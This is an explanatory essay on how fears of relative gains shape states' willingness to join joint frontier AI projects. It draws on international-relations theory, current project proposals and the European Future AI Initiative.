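# Relative-gains fears among member states of a joint frontier AI project

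## Joint frontier AI projects and what members could fear from each other

A joint frontier AI project is a venture in which several governments pay for and oversee the development of AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Every member can be better off than it would be alone, yet one may still be uneasy because another gains more. For example, a mid-sized state might cover a tenth of the cost of a shared model that it could never have built alone. Its hospitals and engineering firms get more done, and its cyber defences improve. A partner with the same access gets three times as much out of the model, without cheating, because it has more data centres, larger software companies and a bigger arms industry. If the first state thinks the two may fall out in ten years' time, it has reason to worry that the project has made it richer but less safe.

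International relations scholars distinguish between absolute and relative gains. A state's absolute gains are what it gets from cooperation compared with what it would have had without it. Its relative gains are what it gets compared with what its partners get. Worry about relative gains is easy to confuse with ordinary bargaining, since in both cases a government demands a larger share. But a government that fears its partner may reject a change that benefits both of them if the partner would gain more, while a government that is only bargaining would accept it.

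Only one venture of roughly this kind exists. Seven European states and the European Commission launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026, and it has not yet started work. All the others are only plans, though some cover sites, voting and funding in detail.

### Why a partner's lead might be dangerous

Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, over weeks or months, until the model predicts text, code or images well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, fit on storage that one person could carry. Anyone who has the weights and enough "compute", meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, can run the model.

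Compute also makes frontier AI expensive. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, uses "frontier" only for models that took more compute to train than any before them and that may threaten national security. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. Belfield thought training compute could grow another ten-thousandfold by 2030, at a total cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could pay that alone, which is the simplest argument for pooling resources.

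Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, makes an alarming argument for why a state should mind a partner doing well. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) asks readers to assume that the best systems bring a decisive economic and military advantage. If so, a state either owns one or lives "at the mercy of those who build, own, and control them". He was writing just after Washington had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, the leading American model, with its allies as bystanders. He worries about the United States, but his argument applies to any partner that ends up with the better system.

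A lead might also compound. Leicht budgets for coding agents that would speed up the project's own research, and a member with better agents could use them to build even better ones. William MacAskill, a philosopher, addresses this risk in a draft treaty published with Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Members could train large models of their own only with the project's approval, and under oversight that checks whether those models could automate much of AI research.

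These arguments rest on disputed premises, and Leicht, who counts himself among the sceptics, lists the objections: a fast follower may do well enough, the United States may prove steadier than it looks, or another technical approach may catch up. The first objection matters most for relative gains. A gap of a few months is a nuisance if the smaller state can cheaply copy its partner's progress in that time, but a serious reason to hesitate if the partner can use those months to build a lead that the smaller state cannot close.

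### The leading power with its allies

The plans differ a good deal in whom they let in, and what the members would have to fear changes with it.

MacAskill would build his project around the leading power, the state whose developers are ahead when governments negotiate, which at present is the United States. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. AGI here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and some countries essential to the supply of chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to buy in later as an ordinary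 member.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. In return, the members would ban frontier training anywhere else. MacAskill presents this as work in progress and is sure many of the specifics are wrong.

That ban increases the fear because it weakens a member's outside option, which is the best a state can do if it stays out of a project or leaves it. A member that has given up frontier training has little to go back to. Its greatest fear is that the United States will wait until the system works and then take full control of the data centres. MacAskill names that danger, and much of the plan is designed to address it. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of all the founding governments would have access to kill switches,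 and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Votes would be allocated by ownership, so the United States could decide most questions by itself, but not the most serious ones.

These safeguards address seizure. They do much less to stop a member from getting ahead because its contractors learn more than anyone else from building the system. Most of those contractors would probably be American, which could worry the other members. The United States would worry that its partners might take home some of the expertise behind its lead.

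MacAskill also argues that this fear could be useful. Each country will fear being disempowered by the others, so the members will insist on checks and balances, which make a coalition less likely to slide into dictatorship than a single government with AGI. This works only if the fear isn't strong enough to stop states from signing. MacAskill argues that allies would be worse off without the project, because they would have hardly any control over AGI if the United States built it alone. That is reason enough to join for a government that looks only at its own gains, but one that compares itself with the United States would still have to ask whether joining narrows or widens the gap.

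Belfield's version, a US-led public-private partnership with allies, would develop more slowly. The governments would agree on a pilot project, run it, scale up investment based on what they learned, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Starting small would help with relative-gains fears because members could see who benefits while the sums are still modest.

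Access to chips is the incentive to take part. Belfield pairs the partnership with a separate agreement that would bar states without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. This may bring in states that would otherwise stay out, but it also gives them a reason to watch whoever controls the chips.

### Rivals together, or no consortium at all

Neither MacAskill nor Belfield proposes rivals as founding members. A United Nations project could include both the United States and China. MacAskill grants that it would have more legitimacy than his own proposal, but he thinks it would be less feasible, more exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, and likely to require more concessions to authoritarian countries. He also admits that his narrower group is less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict.

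The fear should be strongest in a project between rivals. The United States and China already plan their armed forces with each other in mind, whereas allies have to imagine a future quarrel in which a partner's lead would hurt them. If both countries gained from a shared model but one gained noticeably more, the other could reasonably count the result as a loss.

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested an alternative to a consortium of states, which he called the open global investment model. Private companies would develop advanced AI, and investors worldwide, including governments, could buy shares in them. A state that worried about missing out could buy more shares and collect more of the profit. But shares would not give it the weights or the know-how, and the country where the company is based would keep control of both. The model therefore seems to help a government that wants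 a share of the profit more than one that fears the host country.

### Middle powers on their own

Other plans leave the leading power out. In November 2025, researchers in Oxford published a blueprint for what they called bridge powers, states with strong universities and industry that cannot match the United States or China on their own but might do better by pooling their resources.

Leicht proposes the same idea and puts its cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. Some $275–300 billion of that would buy about three million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class and put them into reasonably secure data centres. The likely first members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation, but Leicht does not trust them to join reliably. Governments would carry most of the early cost and own the resulting company. He expects half his readers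 to take the essay as proof that the project is impossible.

Leicht's main concern is that a member will leave. Washington could offer one government large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and the project would lose that government's contribution at a bad moment. This fear differs from the fear that France, say, will come out of the project stronger than Germany and use its strength against Germany. Leicht would have the members commit most of the money, talent and infrastructure in advance, in a form that a departing member cannot recover. That should hold a coalition together, but it does nothing to reassure a member that thinks its partner is gaining too much, and such a member may be slower to join if leaving is harder.

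Few of these governments see one another as military threats, so they are more likely to quarrel over how to divide the project's benefits. Leicht expects difficult negotiations over where to base the project and would spread it across several cities, which would also spread the tax revenue and the boost to local technology firms. He would buy out roughly half of the coalition's AI sector for about $25 billion and absorb teams from companies like Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, with little regard for their present structures. A government that has spent years supporting a national champion will care whose engineers run the project.

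### The European Future AI Initiative

The one joint project that governments have launched, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is also a middle-power effort. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it with the European Commission. It starts with more than €1 billion, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Private partners have committed €800 million of that over five years, among them the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. The participating states also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). The lab is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's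 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

One hundred million hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running around the clock. Leicht's plan has some 260 times as many. EFAI could not compete with the leading companies at that scale. Its founders instead want it to pursue research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much compute and engineering for a university, and to look beyond the large language models on which today's chatbots run. In June Leicht had mocked EU institutions for turning lofty ambitions into underfunded blue-skies research, and EFAI fits that description fairly well. One advantage of its small size is that it seems unlikely to give any member a decisive lead over the others, unless its research produces something extraordinary.

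The founders have chosen to run EFAI as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets three or more EU states run a joint digital project through a dedicated body. The consortium still needs approvals, which the Commission promised at the launch to speed up. EFAI also has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

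EFAI is very probably the project called the European Frontier AI initiative earlier in the year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported in January that France, Germany and the Commission were driving that project, with the backing of 30 prominent researchers and a launch due in late March. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, reported in February that the early research priorities included AI agents, AI for the physical world and world models, which are systems that learn to predict how an environment behaves. Funding, location and leadership were still undecided. *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary by the think tank CFG, lists resource sharing, security and governance among the things the founders had to get right. If this was the same project, the launch slipped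 by eight months while the group of states behind it grew from two to seven.

The founders have promised open science from a non-profit lab, which removes the disputes that members of a closed project can have over who may use the model, for how long and for what purpose. When a lab publishes its results, Luxembourg can read them on the same day as Germany, but so can the United States and China. Countries with equal access may still gain unequally, since one with more chips and engineers can do more with the same paper. Much also depends on whether openness will cover trained weights as well as publications.

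Members cannot share all the benefits of a joint lab by publishing its results. The lab's researchers will live and pay taxes near its buildings, and the start-ups that the founders hope for will probably settle close by. The choice between spending computing hours on robots or on mathematics will also suit some members' industries better than others'. A state could have full access to everything the lab produces and still lose every argument over where the lab is located and how it uses its computing hours.

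To outsiders, a dispute over a site or a research budget looks like ordinary bargaining, and between Finland and the Netherlands it very likely is. Between states with more reason to distrust each other, the same dispute could come from a fear of relative gains that persists after both have signed. They can no longer act on that fear by staying out, but they can still bargain over the site, the votes and the model weights. Does the fear disappear inside a shared project, or does it become a contest over the project's terms?

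## How concern for relative gains can make a state refuse a profitable deal

Scholars debated relative gains in the 1980s and 1990s with trade, money and arms in mind, but their models are simple enough to apply to almost any joint venture. The dispute goes back to Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist. Realists explain world politics mainly through states' search for security under "anarchy", which here means only that no government stands above states to enforce their agreements or protect them from each other. Waltz wrote in 1979 that insecure states considering working together must ask "Who will gain more?" even if both would gain. If the gains split two to one, the state with the larger share might use the extra to damage or even destroy the other.

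Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, quotes this passage and another in which Waltz adds that neither state need be hostile. Uncertainty about what the other will want later is enough to cause concern. A government might trust its partner's present leaders completely and still worry about whoever replaces them.

### Keohane and the problem of cheating

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted most of Waltz's premises but argued that realists had exaggerated how hard it is for states to cooperate. He treated states as self-interested and assumed that nobody could force them to keep their word. He saw cheating as the obstacle to cooperation and analysed it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do best by cheating, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did.

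Political scientist Steve Miller gives a numerical example in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). Two states each lose 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. Cheating is the better choice whatever the other state does, so both cheat and lose 5 when they could have lost 1. Over three rounds, each loses 15 instead of 3.

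Repetition can help when neither state knows which round will be the last. Suppose each state cooperates until the other cheats, then always cheats. A state that breaks the deal saves 1 today and loses an extra 4 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good as cheating if the chance of another round is at least one in five. Repetition doesn't help if both states know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so neither state has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

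Institutions can strengthen this mechanism. In a 1995 article, Keohane and Martin argued that institutions provide information, lower the cost of making deals, make commitments more credible and help states reward and punish one another. In a joint AI project, for example, inspectors might find out whether a member was secretly training a large model of its own. Keohane and Martin expected even a good treaty to produce cooperation only among states with substantial interests in common.

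All of this concerns broken promises, so it offers little to a state whose partner keeps every promise but still gains three times as much from the shared model.

### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco thought Keohane had dealt with only half of the problem. He argued that states fear that partners will cheat, and also that partners will gain more from a deal that everybody honours. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they all fear falling behind, though some may also want to get ahead. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's conclusion that a state will refuse to join an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it expects its partners to gain more, even if its own gains are large.

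Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff and W is its partner's. U is the value the state places on the outcome after accounting for the gap between the two payoffs, and k, its sensitivity coefficient, is the weight it puts on that gap. A state with k = 0 considers only its own payoff, as Keohane's states do. With k = 1, each unit by which the partner is ahead lowers U by one unit. If the state is ahead, the gap raises U by the same rule.

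Grieco compared k with the "defense coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which measures how strongly a state feels it must match a rival's new weapons with its own. He thought k was always above zero, even between allies, though lower between states that are confident they will never fight each other. His sources' examples of such pairs were Canada and the United States, and Norway and Sweden.

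The two camps were closer than their rhetoric suggests, and disagreed largely about how often k is well above zero. Grieco notes that Keohane accepted that relative gains could impede cooperation over "positional goods" such as status, which are valuable only by comparison. Charles Lipson, another scholar on Keohane's side, expected states to care about relative gains in security matters. Lipson's distinction between security and other matters is hard to apply to frontier AI, since the same model can help a hospital and plan a cyberattack.

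A positive k also weakens Keohane's remedy for cheating, even when the deal benefits both sides equally. In Miller's game, a state that cheats a trusting partner gains 10 more than its partner in that round. With k = 0.5, that lead adds 5 to the cheater's payoff. The chance of another round must then be at least 60 percent to deter cheating, up from 20 percent with k = 0. With k = 1, it must be at least 73 percent. States that care about relative gains therefore need stricter monitoring or a longer shared future to sustain the same deal.

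### Why fear turns into demands over shares

Suppose two states, A and B, are considering a joint project. Each would get 4 alone. Together, A would get 10 and B would get 6, so both would be better off.

B values the deal at 6 − 4k. It values staying out at 4, because there is no gap between the two when each is on its own. B therefore joins only if 6 − 4k exceeds 4, so k must be below 0.5. If B worries more than that about the gap, it turns down a deal that would improve its own position by 50 percent.

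A can change B's mind by giving up some of its gain. If A transfers 1 to B, they get 9 and 7. B's payoff rises and the gap shrinks from 4 to 2, so B now joins if k is below 1.5.

| Transfer from A to B | A gets | B gets | B joins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | k is below 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 | k is below 0.83 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | k is below 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | k is below 3.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | k has any value |

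Each unit that A hands over is worth 1 + 2k to B: one for the unit itself, and 2k because the transfer narrows the gap between them by two units. This is why a frightened government bargains so hard over its share. But if A has the same k, it also loses 1 + 2k by giving up that unit, so fear makes the concession harder to grant as well as more valuable to receive.

Concern for relative gains also narrows the range of deals that both states can accept. If neither cares about the gap, both will accept any division of the 16 units that gives each more than 4. If both have k = 0.5, each must get more than 6, and if both have k = 1, more than about 6.7. As k rises, the range shrinks toward an even split of 8 each, which both would still accept.

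An even split of this kind is harder to arrange in a real project than in theory, because the formula measures all gains in the same unit, as if money could make up for a military advantage. If A gains more because it has more data centres and better software companies, it cannot simply transfer part of that gain to B. It can offer B things that the project controls, such as contracts, a laboratory, computing time or votes. B may accept these as compensation, but they may not make it any safer.

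### Telling fear from bargaining

B's wish for a transfer doesn't show that it is afraid of A, since any state would prefer 7 to 6.

Miller, drawing on the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, takes this point much further. He argues that when states divide something, whatever one gets the other loses, so all gains are relative and the whole debate was poorly framed. His example is the 1993 agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed the existing situation on their disputed border. India lost compared with what it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

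This fits a joint project less well than it fits a border, where the amount of land is fixed. A and B compete over how to divide the 16 units, but they would have only 8 between them if they worked apart. Wagner's argument explains why they quarrel about the division, but not why B would refuse a deal that gives it 6 instead of 4. B would do that only if it disliked A's gain in itself or was bluffing in the hope of a better offer.

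James Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), explains why even states without relative-gains fears can take a long time to agree. They must settle on a deal before they can enforce it. A long shared future makes cheating less attractive, as Keohane said, but it also means that the parties will live with the terms for longer, so they have more reason to hold out for better ones. A government that expects a laboratory to run for thirty years will bargain harder over where to build it than one that expects it to close in three.

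Fear is easier to see when a change helps both sides. Suppose engineers find an improvement that raises A's payoff from 10 to 13 and B's from 6 to 6.5. If B is only bargaining, it accepts. If B has k = 0.4, it valued the original deal at 4.4, just above the 4 it would have alone, but values the improved one at 3.9, so it leaves. The same B would also prefer that A throw away 2 units, even if nobody else received them, whereas a purely self-interested government would not care.

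Grieco's historical examples are hard to sort in this way. Europe's first attempt at monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976. According to the studies he cites, Britain, France, Ireland and Italy felt they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany gained too much. The European Monetary System, which replaced it, included special subsidies to attract Italy and Ireland. In the late 1960s Norway warmed to a proposed Nordic economic union partly because Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry.

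These cases show that unequal gains can wreck a scheme and that payments can persuade reluctant states to join. They aren't evidence that Norway feared Sweden, because a Norwegian government that cared only about Norwegian industry would also have wanted the bank. Norway also had little reason to fear Sweden in 1968.

### What a state would have without the deal

Lieshout, a Dutch political scientist, thought that Grieco had left out the most important comparison, which is between accepting the deal and having no deal. Under Grieco's rule, a state should refuse a deal when its partner would gain more. But a state facing certain destruction by an enemy will accept an alliance even if its ally gains far more than it does. Conversely, a state should refuse a deal that favours it over its partner if it would be better off without one.

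Lieshout also found that Grieco's formula and his verbal rule give different answers. Suppose a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner expects 60. Under the verbal rule, the state should refuse. With k = 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state should accept. Lieshout counts this against the formula. It seems more reasonable to count it against the verbal rule, under which a state would give up 25 units because its partner was getting 26. Under the formula, a large enough gain can outweigh the fear, and few governments would behave otherwise.

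His point about the outside option is much more damaging, because it can reverse the result. In the example, A and B started out level. Suppose instead that A could get 9 alone and B still only 4, while the joint project again gives them 10 and 6. B would then be 4 units behind A inside the project and 5 units behind outside it. Joining raises B's own payoff and narrows the gap, so B should join however large its k is, and a larger k only strengthens its reason to join. A's lead would shrink, which gives A a reason to refuse if it worries about losing that lead.

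The allies in MacAskill's plan for a US-led project may be in B's position, unless the project lets the United States move faster than it could alone and so increases its lead.

Lieshout adds that how much states care about a gap in gains should depend on how evenly matched they are. A much weaker state has no hope of competing and wants to avoid trouble, while a much stronger one has little to fear from its partner's progress. Near equals have the most reason to compare their gains closely. On this view, France and Germany would watch each other more closely than either would watch Luxembourg. That seems right for traditional armed forces, but it is less certain for a technology that might let a small state catch up quickly, or let a large one pull so far ahead that the weaker side loses whatever influence it had.

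### When there are more than two states

The argument so far assumes that A and B are the only states. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) agreed that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. But he showed that the effect shrinks a great deal when there are more competitors, because two states that cooperate also gain on every state that stays out.

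A simple calculation shows why. Suppose there are N equally powerful states, and two of them make a deal from which each gains g. The others gain nothing. One member of the pair now compares its gain with the average gain of all the other states. Its partner is the only one of those N − 1 states that has gained anything, so the average is g/(N − 1). The member's relative gain is therefore:

g − g/(N − 1)

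Suppose two states sign a deal that gives each of them a gain of g and gives other states nothing. A signatory's relative gain is its own gain minus the average gain of all the other states. If the two signatories are the only states, this is zero, because both have gained the same. With three states it is g/2, and with five it is 3g/4. So with three or more states, even a government that cared only about its position relative to others would want to sign.

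A lopsided deal also becomes easier to accept. In the original example, B gained 2 from the project and A gained 6. Suppose there are other states that also have 4 each and are unaffected by the deal.

| Number of states | Average gain of all the others | B's gain compared with that average | B joins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 behind | k is below 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 behind | k is below 2 |
| 4 | 2 | level | k has any value |
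| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 ahead | k has any value |

With five states, B would join a project in which its partner, A, gained three times as much. B's gain relative to the other three states would outweigh its loss relative to A.

The advantage shrinks as more states join, and falls to zero if all five join and gain equally. A member of a club of m states has a relative gain of g(N − m)/(N − 1), so with five states it falls from 3g/4 in a club of two to g/2 in a club of three and g/4 in a club of four. Outsiders therefore have a strong reason to join, but members who care about their relative position have a reason to exclude them. If the two founders cared only about that position, they would admit a third state only if its contribution raised the gain per member by at least half.

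A coalition of middle powers that builds AI together gains ground on the United States and China, so its members have a reason to tolerate uneven gains among themselves. Germany might accept that France benefits more from the project if the alternative is that both fall further behind the United States. Members lack this reason when the project includes the main rival. If the United States and China both join and each mostly fears the other, they are in the same position as if they were the only two states, however many smaller countries also join.

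The calculation also assumes that members can keep the benefits to themselves. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods, which nobody can be prevented from using, when many states cooperate and care about both absolute and relative gains. This could happen if two of five states pay for research and publish all of it. All five would receive the same benefit but only those two would bear the cost, so they would end up worse off relative to the other three. The European Future AI Initiative, which has promised open science, could be in this position, although at its present size the loss would be small.

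### The replies to Snidal

The calculation is weak because its average treats every other state as equally dangerous, and governments rarely do. Suppose B assigns half of its worry to A and spreads the rest over states that gain nothing. A's gain of 6 then counts as 3, and B joins if k is below 2, whether there are three states in the world or thirty. If B worries only about A, the limit on k falls back to 0.5. In this example, having more states removes the problem only if A accounts for no more than a third of B's worry.

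More partners can still help, and Grieco made a similar point before Snidal's article appeared. According to reading notes on the blog *Knowledge Should Be Free* (2021), he expected realist states to prefer arrangements with more partners because that reduces the risk of unequal gains. Keohane's school preferred fewer partners, since small groups can negotiate and catch cheats more easily. A large AI consortium might therefore ease its members' fears about one another but make it harder to tell whether they are all following the rules.

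James Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputed two other assumptions, including the assumption that states compare gains in absolute amounts. He argued that they compare percentage gains instead. Suppose a state with 100 units and a state with 50 both gain 10. The gap between them is still 50, but the larger state has grown by 10 percent and the smaller one by 20 percent. By Mosher's measure, the larger state has lost ground even though both gained the same amount.

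He also pointed out that new states today form when old ones break up, rather than arriving as additional competitors of full size. If one of four equal powers splits in half, there are five states, but the other three still face each other as before, and it is hard to see why they should worry less about relative gains. Mosher concluded that concern for relative gains can continue to inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises. He used this to make predictions about break-ups such as that of the Soviet Union and mergers such as the European Union.

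His criticism applies well to AI, since the number of countries matters much less than the number that could plausibly lead. The United States and China are the obvious candidates, and a successful coalition of middle powers might be a third. In the example above, fear still limits what B will accept when there are three contenders of roughly equal weight, and the limit disappears only when there is a fourth.

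Grieco replied to Snidal in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), an exchange that also included Robert Powell, who had built his own model. Each of the three conceded some points, but they did not settle the dispute. Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important reasons why states might be sensitive to gaps in gains.

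Snidal defended his result with an additional proof meant to show that the effect of relative gains diminishes as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked. Powell weighed different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them. Both described their work as building on realism as well as on Keohane's side of the debate, and neither claimed that realists had made up the problem.

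Two years earlier, Snidal had made his most important concession, that relative gains could affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate international politics. Frontier AI looks very much like that situation. For a project between the United States and China, this concession probably matters more than his main result. The main result is a better guide for Canada, Germany and Japan, which have two larger powers to worry about and little reason to fear one another.

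None of these models explains where k comes from. Grieco thought it varied with circumstances but never fell to zero, while Keohane's models left it out. Miller credits Powell with pointing out that this turned much of the debate into a quarrel over assumptions, which evidence about states' behaviour could not settle. Powell instead tried to explain a state's concern about gaps by asking whether a partner could use its lead to do harm.

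## When relative gains should matter and what the evidence shows

Grieco treated concern about a partner's gains as part of how states see the world. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derived it from their circumstances. The states in his model want only to do as well as they can for themselves over the long run. If a partner can use its lead to wage war without unacceptable losses, a state that falls behind may lose out later, and a sensible government will take that into account before it signs an agreement. If the partner would lose more by fighting than it could win, the government can ignore the lead.

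Drawing on a later article by Powell, Miller adds that this concern should rise and fall with the dangers the state faces, for example with whether the weapons available at the time favour attack or defence.

### When a partner can use its lead

A simplified illustration adds a second stage to the example of A and B. Each gets 4 alone, and together A gets 10 and B gets 6. Suppose A can then use its lead to take three quarters of the gap between them, by attack or by threat, but loses 1 unit in doing so. The gap is 4, so A would take 3 and come out 2 ahead. B would end up with 3, less than the 4 it gets alone, so it refuses to join. If A would instead lose 5 units by turning on B, it would not do so, and B would join and keep its 6.

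In both cases B cares only about its own payoff. Yet when A would lose little by coercing B, B behaves as if it had a sensitivity coefficient (k) of 0.75 in Grieco's formula, and when A would lose a lot, as if k were zero. If B thinks A will turn hostile with probability p, k becomes 0.75p, and B joins as long as p is below two thirds. A gap of less than about 1.33 doesn't matter, because A would have to give up 1 unit to exploit it and would gain less than that.

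Members of a joint AI project have more reason to fear economic extortion and cyberattacks than invasion. No plausible AI lead would make Germany fear a French invasion. Nuclear weapons also make it extremely dangerous to attack France or Britain, and an AI lead would change that only if it helped an attacker find or disable the weapons. Fearon includes economic extortion among the dangers, and it takes far fewer resources than war. A member that controls the project's data centres could threaten to cut off a partner whose hospitals and banks had come to rely on them. Cyberattacks also take few resources, and the attacker can deny them.

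Relative gains also matter more when they turn quickly into military strength. Grinberg (2021), in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, found that states at war allow trade with the enemy in products that the enemy needs a long time to convert into military capability, and in products essential to their own economies. By the first criterion, a state could share a model that finds new battery materials even with a rival, since years would pass before the materials reached a weapon. But a model that breaks into computer networks is useful to an attacker the same day, and a general-purpose model may have both abilities.

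### When today's gap widens tomorrow's

In 1996 John Matthews added a condition, arguing that a gap should worry a state when it makes the next gap larger. A country that wins the first orders for a new airliner may be better placed to win later ones, because each aircraft costs less to build than the last and the profits pay for the next design. Selling more wheat than a neighbour this year hardly helps a country do so again next year.

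AI research could be an extreme case because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. The best measurement comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at the American developer Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, at least on tasks with a clear measure of success. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

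If one developer worked at 1.9 times the old pace and another stayed at the old pace, the faster one would pull ahead by 0.9 years' worth of old progress every year. After two years it would be almost two years ahead by that measure. The gap would grow faster still if each better model raised the pace again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.)

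None of this shows that one state will pull away from another. METR compared Anthropic's models with Anthropic's own earlier ones. A lead compounds only if the leader speeds up more than the follower, and when METR included all developers' models, its estimate of the acceleration was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. If both sides sped up equally, the follower would match the leader's present models sooner than before. A higher score on well-defined tasks also falls far short of the ability to coerce another country, and a government may not be able to use all the capabilities of a company on its territory.

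METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how unwilling a leader can be to share what makes it fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the assessment, it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Any company might guard its trade secrets this way, even with no thought of national security. But members of a joint project would have to decide whether to share this sort of information with one another.

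Compounding gains need not divide the member states, because each can speed up its own research by using the shared model. Even with equal access, though, the members with the most computing power would benefit most.

### When there are more competitors

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, reached a conclusion similar to Snidal's for different reasons. When there are several great powers, alliances shift. A state that cuts trade to hold down one partner may later need that partner against another state, so it cannot count on being safer. Liberman also thought that the countries that threaten each other most tend to gain little relative to each other from trade, and that economic conflict can itself make an opponent more dangerous. Relative economic gains did not seem to matter much in either of his historical cases, Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American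 trade with Japan before the Second.

Both pairs ended up at war, so London and Washington arguably should have worried more. Liberman's prediction that security fears would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War has also held up poorly. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, even though American firms lost business as a result.

His argument applies better to middle powers. Canada would not become safer by holding back German AI, and it might want German help against pressure from Washington or Beijing.

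### Fighting over shares without fear

States can quarrel bitterly over a deal even if none of these conditions holds. In a 1991 article on global communications, Stephen Krasner described disputes over matters such as radio frequencies. All countries gain from a plan that stops their stations from interfering with one another, but many plans would work, and each country prefers the one that gives it the best frequencies. Krasner called this "life on the Pareto frontier", where no country can do better unless another does worse. He thought such conflicts were more common than problems of cheating, and that powerful states usually got their way.

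Fearon modeled how long bargaining standoffs last. In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, so each waits for the other to give in. While they wait, both go without the benefits of cooperating.

In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, say 6 a year instead of 5. A state that holds out for another year gives up the 5 it could have had. If the other side then gives in, that state receives an extra 1 every year from then on. The value of this gain today depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a state marks down a benefit for each year it has to wait. The gain is worth 10 today at a rate of 10 percent and 50 at a rate of 2 percent, so a patient state has far more reason to hold out.

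| Discount rate | Value today of winning the better deal | Average delay | Chance of a deal within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 20 | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 50 | 5 years | 18% |

The top row is Fearon's own example, and the others follow from his formula. All the rows describe the slowest version of the contest. In other versions, one side may concede at the outset. Allowing compromise offers could also shorten the contest, although Fearon shows that long delays remain possible. The key point is that neither state fears the other at all.

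Governments often hold out for better terms in trade negotiations. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the decisive concessions only when the American president's authority to sign a deal was about to expire. In later decades, they learned to let deadlines pass. The Uruguay Round missed several deadlines while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that governments bargained hard because they expected the agreement to bind them.

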